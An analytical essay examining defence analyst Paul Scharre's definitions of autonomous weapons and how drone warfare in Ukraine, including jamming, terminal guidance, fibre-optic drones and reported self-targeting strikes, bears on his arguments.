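# Paul Scharre on drones and AI in Ukraine and other recent wars

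## Who Paul Scharre is and what he counts as an autonomous weapon

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who has written for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which search for, select and attack targets without further human decision once activated. He served in the US Army Rangers, worked at the Pentagon, and is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. When his first book on the subject came out in 2018, few autonomous weapons existed, and nearly all of them defended ships, vehicles and bases against missiles. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other with enormous numbers of drones, and armed forces have used AI software to help find targets in Gaza and Iran. How far these wars have brought autonomous weapons into use depends largely on how one defines them, and Scharre's definition is unusually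 precise.

Scharre came to the subject as a soldier. He led a reconnaissance team in the 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his official CNAS biography, *Paul Scharre*. He told TIME in 2023 that his unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007, and that he was waiting for a technician in a heavy protective suit when a small robot rolled up instead.

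An earlier episode matters more to his argument. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes lying with a sniper team on an Afghan mountain in 2004 when a girl of five or six, with two goats, walked slowly around them and reported their position by radio. Taliban fighters came afterward. Scharre writes that under the laws of war the girl was taking part in hostilities and the team could lawfully have shot her. Nobody suggested it. A machine built to attack every lawful combatant would have fired. It is a strong story, but it shows only that legality alone is too loose a specification for such a machine, and an engineer could write a stricter one. The story leaves open the harder question of whether any specification would cover the cases that soldiers settle without discussion.

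Scharre worked on drone policy as a civilian at the Pentagon. In 2009 the Air Force published a long-range plan predicting that computers would outpace people in combat decisions, and asked for guidance on whether machines should ever have authority to kill. The Pentagon had no policy on this. Scharre helped write a stopgap in 2011, which kept lethal decisions under human control "for the foreseeable future", and then led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. A revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the original. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

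Scharre left the Pentagon for CNAS in 2013. His second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about the competition between the United States and China over AI. He told TIME that he also worries about accidents with military AI, and conceded that this puts him in a minority among national-security specialists, who mostly worry about falling behind.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

In interviews, Scharre describes an autonomous weapon as one that makes its own decisions about whom to kill. He said this in a radio interview carried by Michigan Public (2018) and, almost word for word, in a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2015) give a more careful technical definition of an autonomous weapon as one intended, once activated, to select and attack targets that no human has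 specifically decided to attack.

The Pentagon's shorter definition, from 2012, covers a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Scharre and Horowitz's extra clause about what the human has decided answers critics who had pointed out that a homing missile's seeker in some sense "selects" a target. That reading would make autonomous weapons as old as the German torpedoes of the Second World War that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller, and the debate, as Scharre and Horowitz put it, "a lot of fuss for nothing". Their version also avoids claiming that a machine decides things, though Scharre does speak that way on the radio. No definition has won international agreement, then or since.

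To attack a tank with a remotely piloted drone, a pilot watches the video from the drone's camera, finds and chooses the tank, and steers the drone into it. With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds and chooses the tank, but software steers the last stretch and can hold the drone on course even if the radio link drops.

An AI targeting tool searches drone video or satellite images, flags a shape as a probable tank, and may rank it above other candidates. An officer then approves or rejects a strike on a target from the software's list, and a separate weapon carries out any approved strike. Scharre described Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven Smart System, this way in a May 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, saying that the software alerted analysts to things in hours of drone footage and that people stayed in control.

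An autonomous weapon searches for and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. For example, a commander who believes there are tanks somewhere in an area launches the weapon, which flies a search pattern until its software identifies something as a tank, then attacks it. The United States worked on such a weapon in the 1990s but cancelled it before it entered service.

Remotely piloted drones, terminal guidance and targeting tools all leave a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive explicitly classed terminal guidance and tools that flag possible targets as "semi-autonomous", provided that people still decide which targets to attack.

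"It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon," Scharre writes. He compares two weapons that home on enemy radars. The American HARM missile stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to know of a particular radar before firing it. The Israeli Harpy can fly for two and a half hours and dive on whichever enemy radar it detects. The Harpy does not need a more sophisticated sensor than the HARM, but Scharre counts it as an autonomous weapon and the HARM as semi-autonomous.

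The test is harder to apply to the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb that can be dropped on a column of tanks. It scatters forty small discs, each of which fires a slug of metal into a vehicle that it detects below. No one assigns a disc to a particular tank. Scharre admits that the bomb defies categories, but he likens it to a salvo of homing missiles, because each disc can search for only a few seconds and whoever drops the bomb must already know that the column is there. That seems right, but it also means that the definition depends on how long and how widely a weapon can search. Somewhere between a few seconds over a few acres and a few hours over hundreds of kilometres, the target changes from "those tanks" to "any tanks around here", and there is no natural place to draw the line. A drone that a pilot sends towards a tree line, on the hunch that a tank is hiding there, would be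 hard to classify.

Others have found different gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A change of orders would be enough to make these weapons autonomous. CSIS wants to count the targeting software itself as a weapon system. Scharre's definition excludes it, which is reasonable as long as the officer who approves the strike is really making a choice.

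### Why he treats autonomy as a continuum

Scharre does not think that machines become autonomous at a particular moment. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) argued that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term because people use "autonomy" for at least three separate things: how closely a person supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A toaster and a land mine both work unsupervised and use a simple switch, but the mine is dangerous because of the task it performs.

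Scharre usually compares military automation to the automation of cars. Manufacturers added anti-lock brakes, then cruise control that adjusts to traffic, lane keeping, automatic braking and self-parking. Each feature took over one task from the driver. None of them made the car self-driving, but together they show a clear trend in that direction. Even a car with no steering wheel still gets its destination from a passenger. He told 80,000 Hours that armed forces are automating in the same piecemeal way, in finding targets, in processing and presenting the information, and in the missiles and drones that carry out the attack.

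The car analogy is a useful reminder to name the task when calling a drone "autonomous", because a drone may take off, navigate and follow a vehicle on its own while a person chooses every target. But the analogy can also make the steps look more alike than they are. Moving from software that steers towards a chosen tank to software that chooses the tank may be a small change in the code, but it is the change that makes a weapon autonomous under Scharre's definition. When he calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" in *Army of None*, three years after dismissing the phrase, he means only that it chooses its own targets.

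### Air defences and the Patriot accidents

By this definition, armed forces have had autonomous weapons since at least the 1980s, in the form of air and missile defences with an automatic mode. The crew sets in advance what counts as a threat, using criteria such as speed, altitude and radar signature. Once they switch the mode on, the system fires at whatever fits. Armed forces use this mode because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. The US Navy's Aegis system and Phalanx gun work this way, as do the land-based Patriot and devices on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. Scharre and Horowitz listed 30 countries that had such a system in service or in development in 2015.

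In these systems the human is "on the loop", meaning that someone watches and can stop the firing but need not approve it. Their use has also stayed narrow. They defend occupied places and vehicles against missiles, rockets and aircraft, and the crew is close enough to disable them by hand. Antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which target people, would have to tell fighters from armed civilians, and real surrender from fake. At the Carnegie Council, Scharre recalled the men he used to see in the Afghan mountains who carried guns to protect themselves from bandits and were not combatants. He thought there was a case for putting antipersonnel autonomous weapons off limits, but did not commit to it.

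Weapons that search for and attack targets without human supervision stayed rare. The US Navy had one from 1982 to 1994, a missile that flew a search pattern looking for Soviet ships, but never fired it in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It might hit a merchant vessel, and if there was no enemy ship in the area, the Navy would have wasted an expensive missile.

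The Patriot, a supervised autonomous weapon, was among the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, according to a psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s and wrote about it for CNAS (2017). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft.

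The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in March. The Patriot's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the codes to read it anyway. The crew had seconds to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both men aboard. On 2 April another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from a neighbouring Patriot radar. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to operating status. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it immediately fired two interceptors. They locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

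Only White's death comes close to being an autonomous weapon's mistake, and even there a commander had readied the launchers. In the Tornado case, a human in the loop approved the shot. Scharre relies on Army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, largely supports his account. The Army had trained operators to trust the software and work in a mode suited to a heavy missile attack, but they faced about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. However, the board put other faults first, namely identification equipment that performed very poorly and weak links between air-defence units. Those faults would have endangered pilots under a more manual system too.

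The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two incidents in eleven engagements, an error rate of 18 per cent. Scharre includes a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, and puts the rate at 25 per cent. On either count, requiring a person's approval was a poor safeguard when that person had no independent grounds to doubt the screen.

### What he expected before 2022

Scharre starts his forecasts from the radio link between a remotely piloted drone and its pilot. The drone sends video and receives commands over this link, and electronic warfare attacks it. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, strong enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Other equipment sends false signals, for instance to mislead a drone about its position, or traces transmissions to locate the pilot.

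Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could do little of this, but Scharre warned in 2018 that a major power could. The United States would then be unable to stream high-definition video by satellite to drone pilots at home. Jam-resistant links existed, but they had limited range and carried less data.

At the Carnegie Council, Scharre said that if you jam a drone's communications link, "you cut the human out of the system". Russia was already jamming American drones in Syria. Programmers would therefore have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. It might fly home, keep taking pictures, or strike a fixed target that a person had approved before take-off, much as a cruise missile does. They would also have to decide whether it could attack a target nobody had known about, such as a mobile missile launcher. In 2015 Scharre had judged the technology good enough for surveillance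 and for striking fixed targets without a link, but he thought unplanned targets still called for a human in the loop.

He saw personnel costs as a second pressure toward autonomy. One round-the-clock Predator patrol took seven to ten pilots and another twenty people to run the sensors. Fielding tens of thousands of cheap robots made no sense to him at that level of staffing. He expected militaries to give drones more autonomy and, in time, to use swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another so that a few people can command many machines. The war in Ukraine at first went another way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre estimated that there were around 10,000 drones at the front, each with its own pilot.

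He also expected drones to remove the old objection to hunting weapons, because a drone that finds nothing can come back and fly again. In 2018 he was thinking mostly of large, costly machines, such as stealthy combat aircraft and robot ships. He knew that the Islamic State was building crude armed drones, but in this argument he said little about cheap drones that an army expects to lose.

Scharre set no date. He told his audience at the Carnegie Council that slow procurement would cause delays, as would officers who did not want to hand over their jobs. When he asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath said a data link, so that someone could communicate with it in flight. Better links offer a technical alternative to autonomy because they keep a person in touch with the weapon, but better jamming can break that connection. In 2018 Scharre left open which would prevail.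 The question became a practical one in Ukraine, where both armies routinely jam drones.

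## Ukraine: how jamming pushes drones toward autonomy

The most common armed drone at the front in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies into a vehicle or a trench while watching its camera feed through goggles. It costs $200 to $1,000 and typically flies 5 to 15 kilometres, according to Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's drones, in CSIS's public discussion *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). In the same discussion, Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones, estimated that Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024 and that Russia may have used 4 million. Most drones in this war can do little without a link to a human operator.

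### The argument from jamming

Scharre (2024) argued in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that this dependence makes autonomous weapons very valuable. The article, published in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2024, opens with a Ukrainian company's unverified claim to have already fielded such a weapon, the Saker Scout, but the argument does not rest on that claim.

Scharre's reasoning starts with the countermeasures both armies developed as they came to depend on small drones for scouting and attack. The pilot was the obvious weak point, so each side jams the other's links and hunts its pilots. Scharre calls this focus on the pilot "strategically sound", because a remotely piloted drone is useless without one. But if a drone can carry on without a link to its pilot, the enemy has to find and destroy the drone itself. So the better the jamming gets, the more an army gains from drones that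 don't need a link.

His colleague Stacie Pettyjohn had published good evidence for the first half of this argument three weeks earlier, in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). She found that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop drones. She also described how both armies used tracking software to hunt pilots, who have to stay fairly close to their drones.

The second half is less certain. A drone that "needs no link" might be an autonomous weapon, or it might have terminal guidance and a pilot who picked the target before the link went down. Both work despite jamming. Scharre wrote, correctly, that the remotely controlled drones of early 2024 "could be upgraded to become autonomous", but jamming gives an army a reason to buy autonomous weapons only where terminal guidance is not enough.

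### Ten thousand drones, ten thousand pilots

Scharre's other argument is about labour and does not depend on jamming. The 10,000 drones he described at the front need 10,000 pilots. He told 80,000 Hours in the same interview, published in December 2025, that if one person could launch a swarm of 100 drones and tell it where to go and what to do, 100 people could run the same fleet. The original 10,000 pilots could instead run a million drones. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, while every new pilot needs training.

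These round numbers are illustrative, and the real saving would be smaller because, as Scharre acknowledges, people would still have to build the drones, carry them to the front and maintain them. Pilots also outlast their drones. If all 10,000 pilots were Ukrainian and evenly split the 1.5 million drones that Bendett counted for 2024, each would use 150 a year, or one every two or three days. So the one-to-one ratio limits how many drones an army can fly at once, which matters much more for a massed attack than for the daily attrition that makes up much of this war.

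A swarm also needs drones that cooperate. Scharre said that Ukraine had "massive numbers of drones", but that they were mostly remotely controlled and "not really working cooperatively in any way". Even if each drone could find its own target, ten of them might all dive on the same tank and ignore the one beside it. In a swarm, the drones would divide up the targets, attack from several directions at once and adjust when the enemy moved or shot some of them down. Scharre compared the problem to a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls, which no human team could organise but software perhaps could.

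Pettyjohn had already drawn much the same distinction. She described drones in Ukraine as operating in "stacks rather than swarms", with several pilots, each with a drone, coordinating over radios, chat programs or shared digital maps. Even without swarms, Ukraine destroyed Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, as Bondar notes in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found small experiments with swarming but no true swarms. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that small-scale swarms might arrive in 15 to 20 years.

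### What terminal guidance has changed

Bondar's study, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, is the best available test of the jamming argument. In the terminal guidance Bondar describes, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. A red square closes around the target, then one algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone into it. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module that does this, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100.

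The method is well suited to attacking valuable equipment that Russian units have surrounded with portable jammers, which block signals out to 200 or 300 metres. Earlier software could recognise a target only from about 300 metres, so the drone was already at the edge of the jamming when it locked on. By the time of the study, the average recognition distance in combat had grown to about a kilometre, so a pilot could hand over control well outside the jammers' range.

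Her interviewees put the success rate of ordinary drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent, and of strikes with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, ten hits would take on average 50 to 100 ordinary drones, but only about 13 or 14 with the software. If a drone costs $500 and the success rates are in the middle of each range, ten hits cost about $33,000 without the software and about $8,000 with it, including a $100 module on every drone.

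These figures come from interviews, though, not a trial, and some of the people interviewed make the equipment. The figures are also not quite consistent. CSIS summarises them as making a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but going from 15 to 75 per cent is a fivefold increase. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so for them the software might only double the rate. The software will usually get the drone to the tank, but not necessarily to the thin armour, so a hit may not destroy the tank.

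It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from countering jamming. FPV pilots can also miss because the video arrives two or three seconds late, a hill blocks the signal, or the target swerves. Onboard software helps with all of these problems, so armies would want terminal guidance even without jamming. The software also helps beginners, who can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

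All of this technology guides the drone to a target that a person has chosen, so the drone remains semi-autonomous by Scharre's definition. Bondar and the manufacturers sometimes confusingly call the last stretch of the flight "fully autonomous". The technology only partly addresses the labour problem, since an army can train pilots faster but still needs one for each drone in the air.

Jamming would have to reach much further out before terminal guidance stopped being enough. Even then, planners can load a fixed target's position before take-off. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide. They follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, and some compare camera images with stored satellite images to work out where they are. People choose the target, such as a refinery or airfield, long before the drone reaches it. Jamming does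 force a choice between an autonomous weapon and no attack when the target moves and no pilot can see it before the link fails, as with the mobile missile launcher that already worried Scharre in 2018.

Terminal guidance was still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. The use of terminal guidance has since spread. Dozens of Ukrainian units now use an AI-guided drone from The Fourth Law, and Russia also fields AI-enabled drones, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

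But the software still does narrow jobs. Noah Sylvia visited Ukraine and reported in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026) that AI mostly identifies and tracks objects in video and helps drones navigate without satellite signals. He gives the example of Sky Sentinel, a gun turret for shooting down drones. In theory it can pick and engage targets alone, but crews rarely if ever let it because its developers lack good enough training data. The crews steer it by remote control instead.

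In *Interview with a Drone Expert on the Future of AI Warfare* (Sur, Sempere and colleagues, 2025), Scharre said that armies at war have stronger incentives to adopt new technology and find out quickly whether it works. Ukraine has had heavy jamming, a shortage of soldiers and an inventive drone industry for years. If those conditions were enough to make an army routinely let drones choose their targets, we would expect to see it there first. The autonomy Ukraine has widely adopted is much closer to that of a homing missile, which steers itself to a target a person has chosen.

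### The cable

According to the Association of Old Crows, a society of electronic-warfare specialists, Russia fielded the first fibre-optic FPV drones in spring 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. This was shortly after Scharre's article came out. These drones do not need AI to be immune to jamming. Each one unreels a wire-thin cable as it flies, which carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator, so there is no radio signal to jam. The Atlantic Council points out that the picture is also better than over radio and that the drone can fly lower.

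This is the most serious objection to the jamming argument, because a cable lets the pilot control the drone without a radio. Bondar said at the CSIS event that developers turned to cables because "AI is really hard" and a cable was "a much simpler solution" to the same problem.

Cable drones undid months of adaptation on the ground. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, a Ukrainian who evacuates the wounded described how crews had put jammers on their ambulances to keep drones away. Evacuation became very difficult again when the cable drones arrived. According to the Atlantic Council, the countermeasures now include shotguns, physical barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors. Soldiers have to find and destroy the drone itself, which Scharre had predicted, though he expected autonomy to be the cause.

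Manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres for the cable, but its reel is heavy and leaves less room for explosives. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, Ukrainian soldiers complained about the limited range, the long preparation, and stray cable that winds around vehicle wheels. The cable is not especially cheap either. An interview on the podcast Latent Space with Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, which sells a competing guidance module, gives a price of $32 per kilometre. Ten kilometres would then cost $320, several times as much as the module.

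A writer for the online magazine Responsible Statecraft calls the cable a "devolution" of drone technology and takes it as a reason to doubt plans for forces of AI-powered machines, since those machines rely on secure communications with people. But that reliance seems to be a better reason to build machines that depend less on those communications.

Scharre does not seem to have replied directly to the fibre-optic objection. His best reply would be that autonomy saves labour. A cable protects one pilot's link to a drone, but it doesn't let that pilot fly a hundred drones, and a hundred drones trailing cables would be hard to fly as a swarm. The cable therefore weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary, but not the labour argument. If autonomy does prevail in Ukraine, the shortage of people may turn out to be a more important reason than jamming.

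### Evolution or revolution

Pettyjohn's report contains a different objection, that an army can put up with jamming. Hardening a commercial drone against electronic attack would notably raise its price. Both armies preferred to buy more cheap drones and accept the losses, a policy she calls "resiliency through reconstitution". Under this policy, an army whose drones succeed 10 per cent of the time would send ten of them.

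She concluded more broadly that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine, but through evolution rather than revolution. People still piloted most of them. The drones were small, so their effects were local, and they were not broadly networked. Each side copied the other so quickly that neither kept an advantage. Artillery still did the most to decide battles, because even many small drones could not match the explosive power of a barrage. Scharre links to the report in his article but does not dispute it.

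He hardly needed to, because Pettyjohn was describing the war up to August 2023, mostly from published sources and without fieldwork in Ukraine, while Scharre was forecasting. She also allowed that drones might "truly revolutionize warfare" once they became more autonomous and better connected, which is close to his view.

Her verdict on artillery is out of date. Michael Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn wrote in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that by 2026 drones were causing 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the zone around the front line. Horowitz, Scharre's co-author from 2015, says in the CFR podcast *Autonomous Ukraine* that drones in large numbers are "fundamentally transforming" how countries fight. That sounds much more like a revolution, but the change he describes comes from millions of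 cheap one-way drones and did not require drones that choose their own targets.

### The front, the fleet and the thirty-day war

Scharre also told 80,000 Hours that drones seemed to be making the front in Ukraine more static, an effect that has little to do with autonomy. An army has to gather troops and vehicles before it can break through. With drones constantly overhead, the other side sees them gathering and prepares its defence. He cautioned that the front was static for many reasons.

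The events of 2026 fit this only partly. After a year of Russian advances, Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February and kept gaining ground through the spring. In June, CFR described the front as "fluid". This was not a breakthrough, since 78 square miles is a small area in a country of more than 230,000. But Horowitz and his co-authors credit the gains largely to drones, which helped Ukraine attack by striking Russian radars, jammers and supply routes, some of them 30 to 100 kilometres behind the lines.

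Scharre's mechanism still seems sound, within limits. Ukrainian troops increasingly advance at night, in bad weather or under trees, when Russian drones have trouble seeing them. They would have little reason to do this if being seen did not matter. But events in the spring of 2026 count against the idea that drones must always favour the defence. Pettyjohn wrote in 2024 that attacks had become "difficult but not impossible", and that view has held up better.

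At sea, the attacker clearly benefited. Scharre says that Ukraine "basically neutralised" Russia's Black Sea Fleet by sinking or damaging several warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars, using small drone boats packed with explosives that cost a few tens of millions in total. The cost ratio was roughly ten to one in Ukraine's favour. The boats were remotely piloted. Bondar explained at the CSIS event that long-distance control had been the main obstacle until Ukrainian engineers fitted the boats with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, which let them strike ships 300 to 400 kilometres away.

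The most lopsided success in Scharre's account of the war came from a better communications link, Starlink. But Starlink belongs to a private American company, and Horowitz and his co-authors count it among the suppliers that Ukraine cannot fully rely on. A navy that feared losing its satellite connection would have a reason to want autonomous boats even if the enemy never managed to jam the signal.

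"On paper, Russia should have ended that war in 30 days," Scharre told 80,000 Hours, and he admits he was among the many analysts who expected it to. They had counted the equipment but could not measure morale, leadership, cohesion or corruption, and Ukraine did far better on all four. He thinks AI will make such misjudgements more likely in one respect, because more of an army's strength will lie in its software. Analysts can count the other side's tanks and aircraft, but they may not be able to tell whose swarming algorithm is better until the two sides fight.

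## Ukraine: reported attacks by drones that chose their own targets

Three reports from Ukraine describe drones that went beyond terminal guidance and picked their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker made the first such claim in 2023. Another Ukrainian manufacturer said in June 2026 that its drones had killed two Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators blamed the deaths of three civilians on a Russian drone with an AI computer on board. The Russian drone has the strongest evidence behind it but is the hardest of the three to classify as an autonomous weapon.

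### The Saker Scout

The drone maker Saker said that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In his February 2024 article, Scharre cited an October 2023 Forbes report of the claim and cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. He gives no date, place or target for the attacks. Saker also has an obvious commercial reason to make the claim, so it is weak evidence that any attack took place.

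Scharre concluded that the technology for such a weapon "certainly exists". He thought drones that search out their own targets were a "small technical step" further, though a large moral and legal one. He warned that time to regulate them was running out.

A drone that chooses its own targets is technically plausible, whether or not Saker's ever worked, because its code would differ little from that of a drone with terminal guidance. Making one reliable is harder, as the crews of the Sky Sentinel gun turret found.

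Scharre is less careful about timing. He writes that "the deployment of Saker's drone" shows that the window for regulation is closing, right after saying that nobody had verified it. Later in the same article he says that autonomous weapons "have not yet been fully developed". His argument doesn't depend on the deployment, because if the technology exists and is cheap to copy, governments have little time whether or not the drone was deployed.

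### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported the second claim, from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a short summary of the report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. In a longer analysis, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako places the test near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

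The drones flew in what the report called "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no link to a person. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Nobody could watch the attack, so the results came from later reconnaissance, which found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*.

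If this account is right, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons by Scharre's definition, because people chose an area and software chose what to attack inside it. They were also crude, because a drone that attacks everything it sees does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Much as with a minefield, the safety of civilians depends entirely on whether the people who launched the drone were right that there were none in the area.

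Kokhanovskyy gives a place, a rough date and a result, which is more than Saker offered. He also described something that Ukraine's rules currently forbid, which a Ukrainian arms maker seems unlikely to invent. But he thinks those rules should change, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step. Soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 could also have died in many ways, so finding their bodies later does not establish what killed them.

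The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it probably will not, because Ukraine officially has no such weapons. He also points out that any drone without a data link is protected from jamming but may leave no video or operator's log, and so little evidence of what it did.

Mako says that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people. That is debatable, because a 2021 United Nations report mentioned by Just Security covers the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some accounts call the ten quadcopters a swarm, though Kokhanovskyy did not describe them coordinating with one another.

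### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in The New York Times in August, Andrew Kramer (2026) reported that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

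Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news outlet's summary of the report, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three was flying with about five others, and none was sending radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars.

This suggests that no pilot was steering. But a drone that only compared its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain would look much the same from outside, and Ukraine's long-range drones already navigate that way to targets that people have chosen. The code is stronger evidence of whether the drone could choose its own targets. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer was not encrypted, and that they could see which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

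Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two of the recovered drones contained its product, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The account of the code depends on statements by officials whose country is at war with Russia. The day after the Times published its article, UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapons controls*, a bulletin from the UN's Geneva office, still called reports of fully autonomous drones "unconfirmed".

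Even so, this is much better evidence than one manufacturer's recollection, because there are several drones to examine and outside specialists have publicly endorsed the finding. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with self-targeting drones, and that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

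It is harder to say whether it was an autonomous weapon. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, that depends on whether a human specifically decided to attack the target, and somebody had decided to attack this gas station. If the station was the target, the software only picked the spot to hit, which is similar to terminal guidance. If the target was a tank that nobody had looked at before launch, the software chose it.

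Operation Spiderweb raises the same problem. In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the groups of targets on their screens, but according to Just Security, each drone could also identify and prioritise targets and carry on without its radio link.

The Russian drone's software also didn't choose the three people who died, since the drone hit a wall on its way to something else. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drone's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but the article pays too little attention to the gas station itself. Anyone who sends a bomb to a gas station in a city can expect people to be there, so the operators bear most of the blame for these deaths, regardless of how the drone found the tanks.

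Ukraine says that Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, aiming at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine was also testing AI that selects targets independently, in occupied Crimea. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests.

### How autonomous, and what Scharre has said since

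In an October 2026 article for CFR, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous. That fits the Ukrainian cases well. The drones near Bakhmut were allowed to search a whole area and attack anything in it, while the drone in Zaporizhzhia was limited to one gas station. Headlines called both "fully autonomous", which hides most of what a commander or a lawyer would want to know. Horowitz had already complained in March, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody knows what they mean" by the phrase.

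Scharre would probably agree, since he has long treated autonomy as a continuum. But a ban requires a cutoff, and treating autonomy as a matter of degree doesn't provide one.

He does not seem to have published a judgement on either of the later reports. On 27 August 2026, three days after the Times story, he spoke on CNN about the arrival of fully autonomous weapons, the dangers of handing targeting to machines and what governments could do, according to his think tank's notice of the interview, *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2026). The notice does not name either attack.

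His clearest recent statement on the subject is *Losing the War of the Future*, a June essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Scharre (2026) credited Ukraine with terminal guidance over several hundred metres and with long-range drones that navigate by camera. He wrote in the future tense about drones that search wide areas and attack "all on their own". The essay was circulating within two weeks of the New Scientist report, so he may have finished it before he heard of the test. It also predates the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

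### Human judgement before an attack

Scharre's 2024 article proposes regulating the use of autonomous weapons rather than banning them entirely. He later told 80,000 Hours that they could be acceptable for some battlefield uses.

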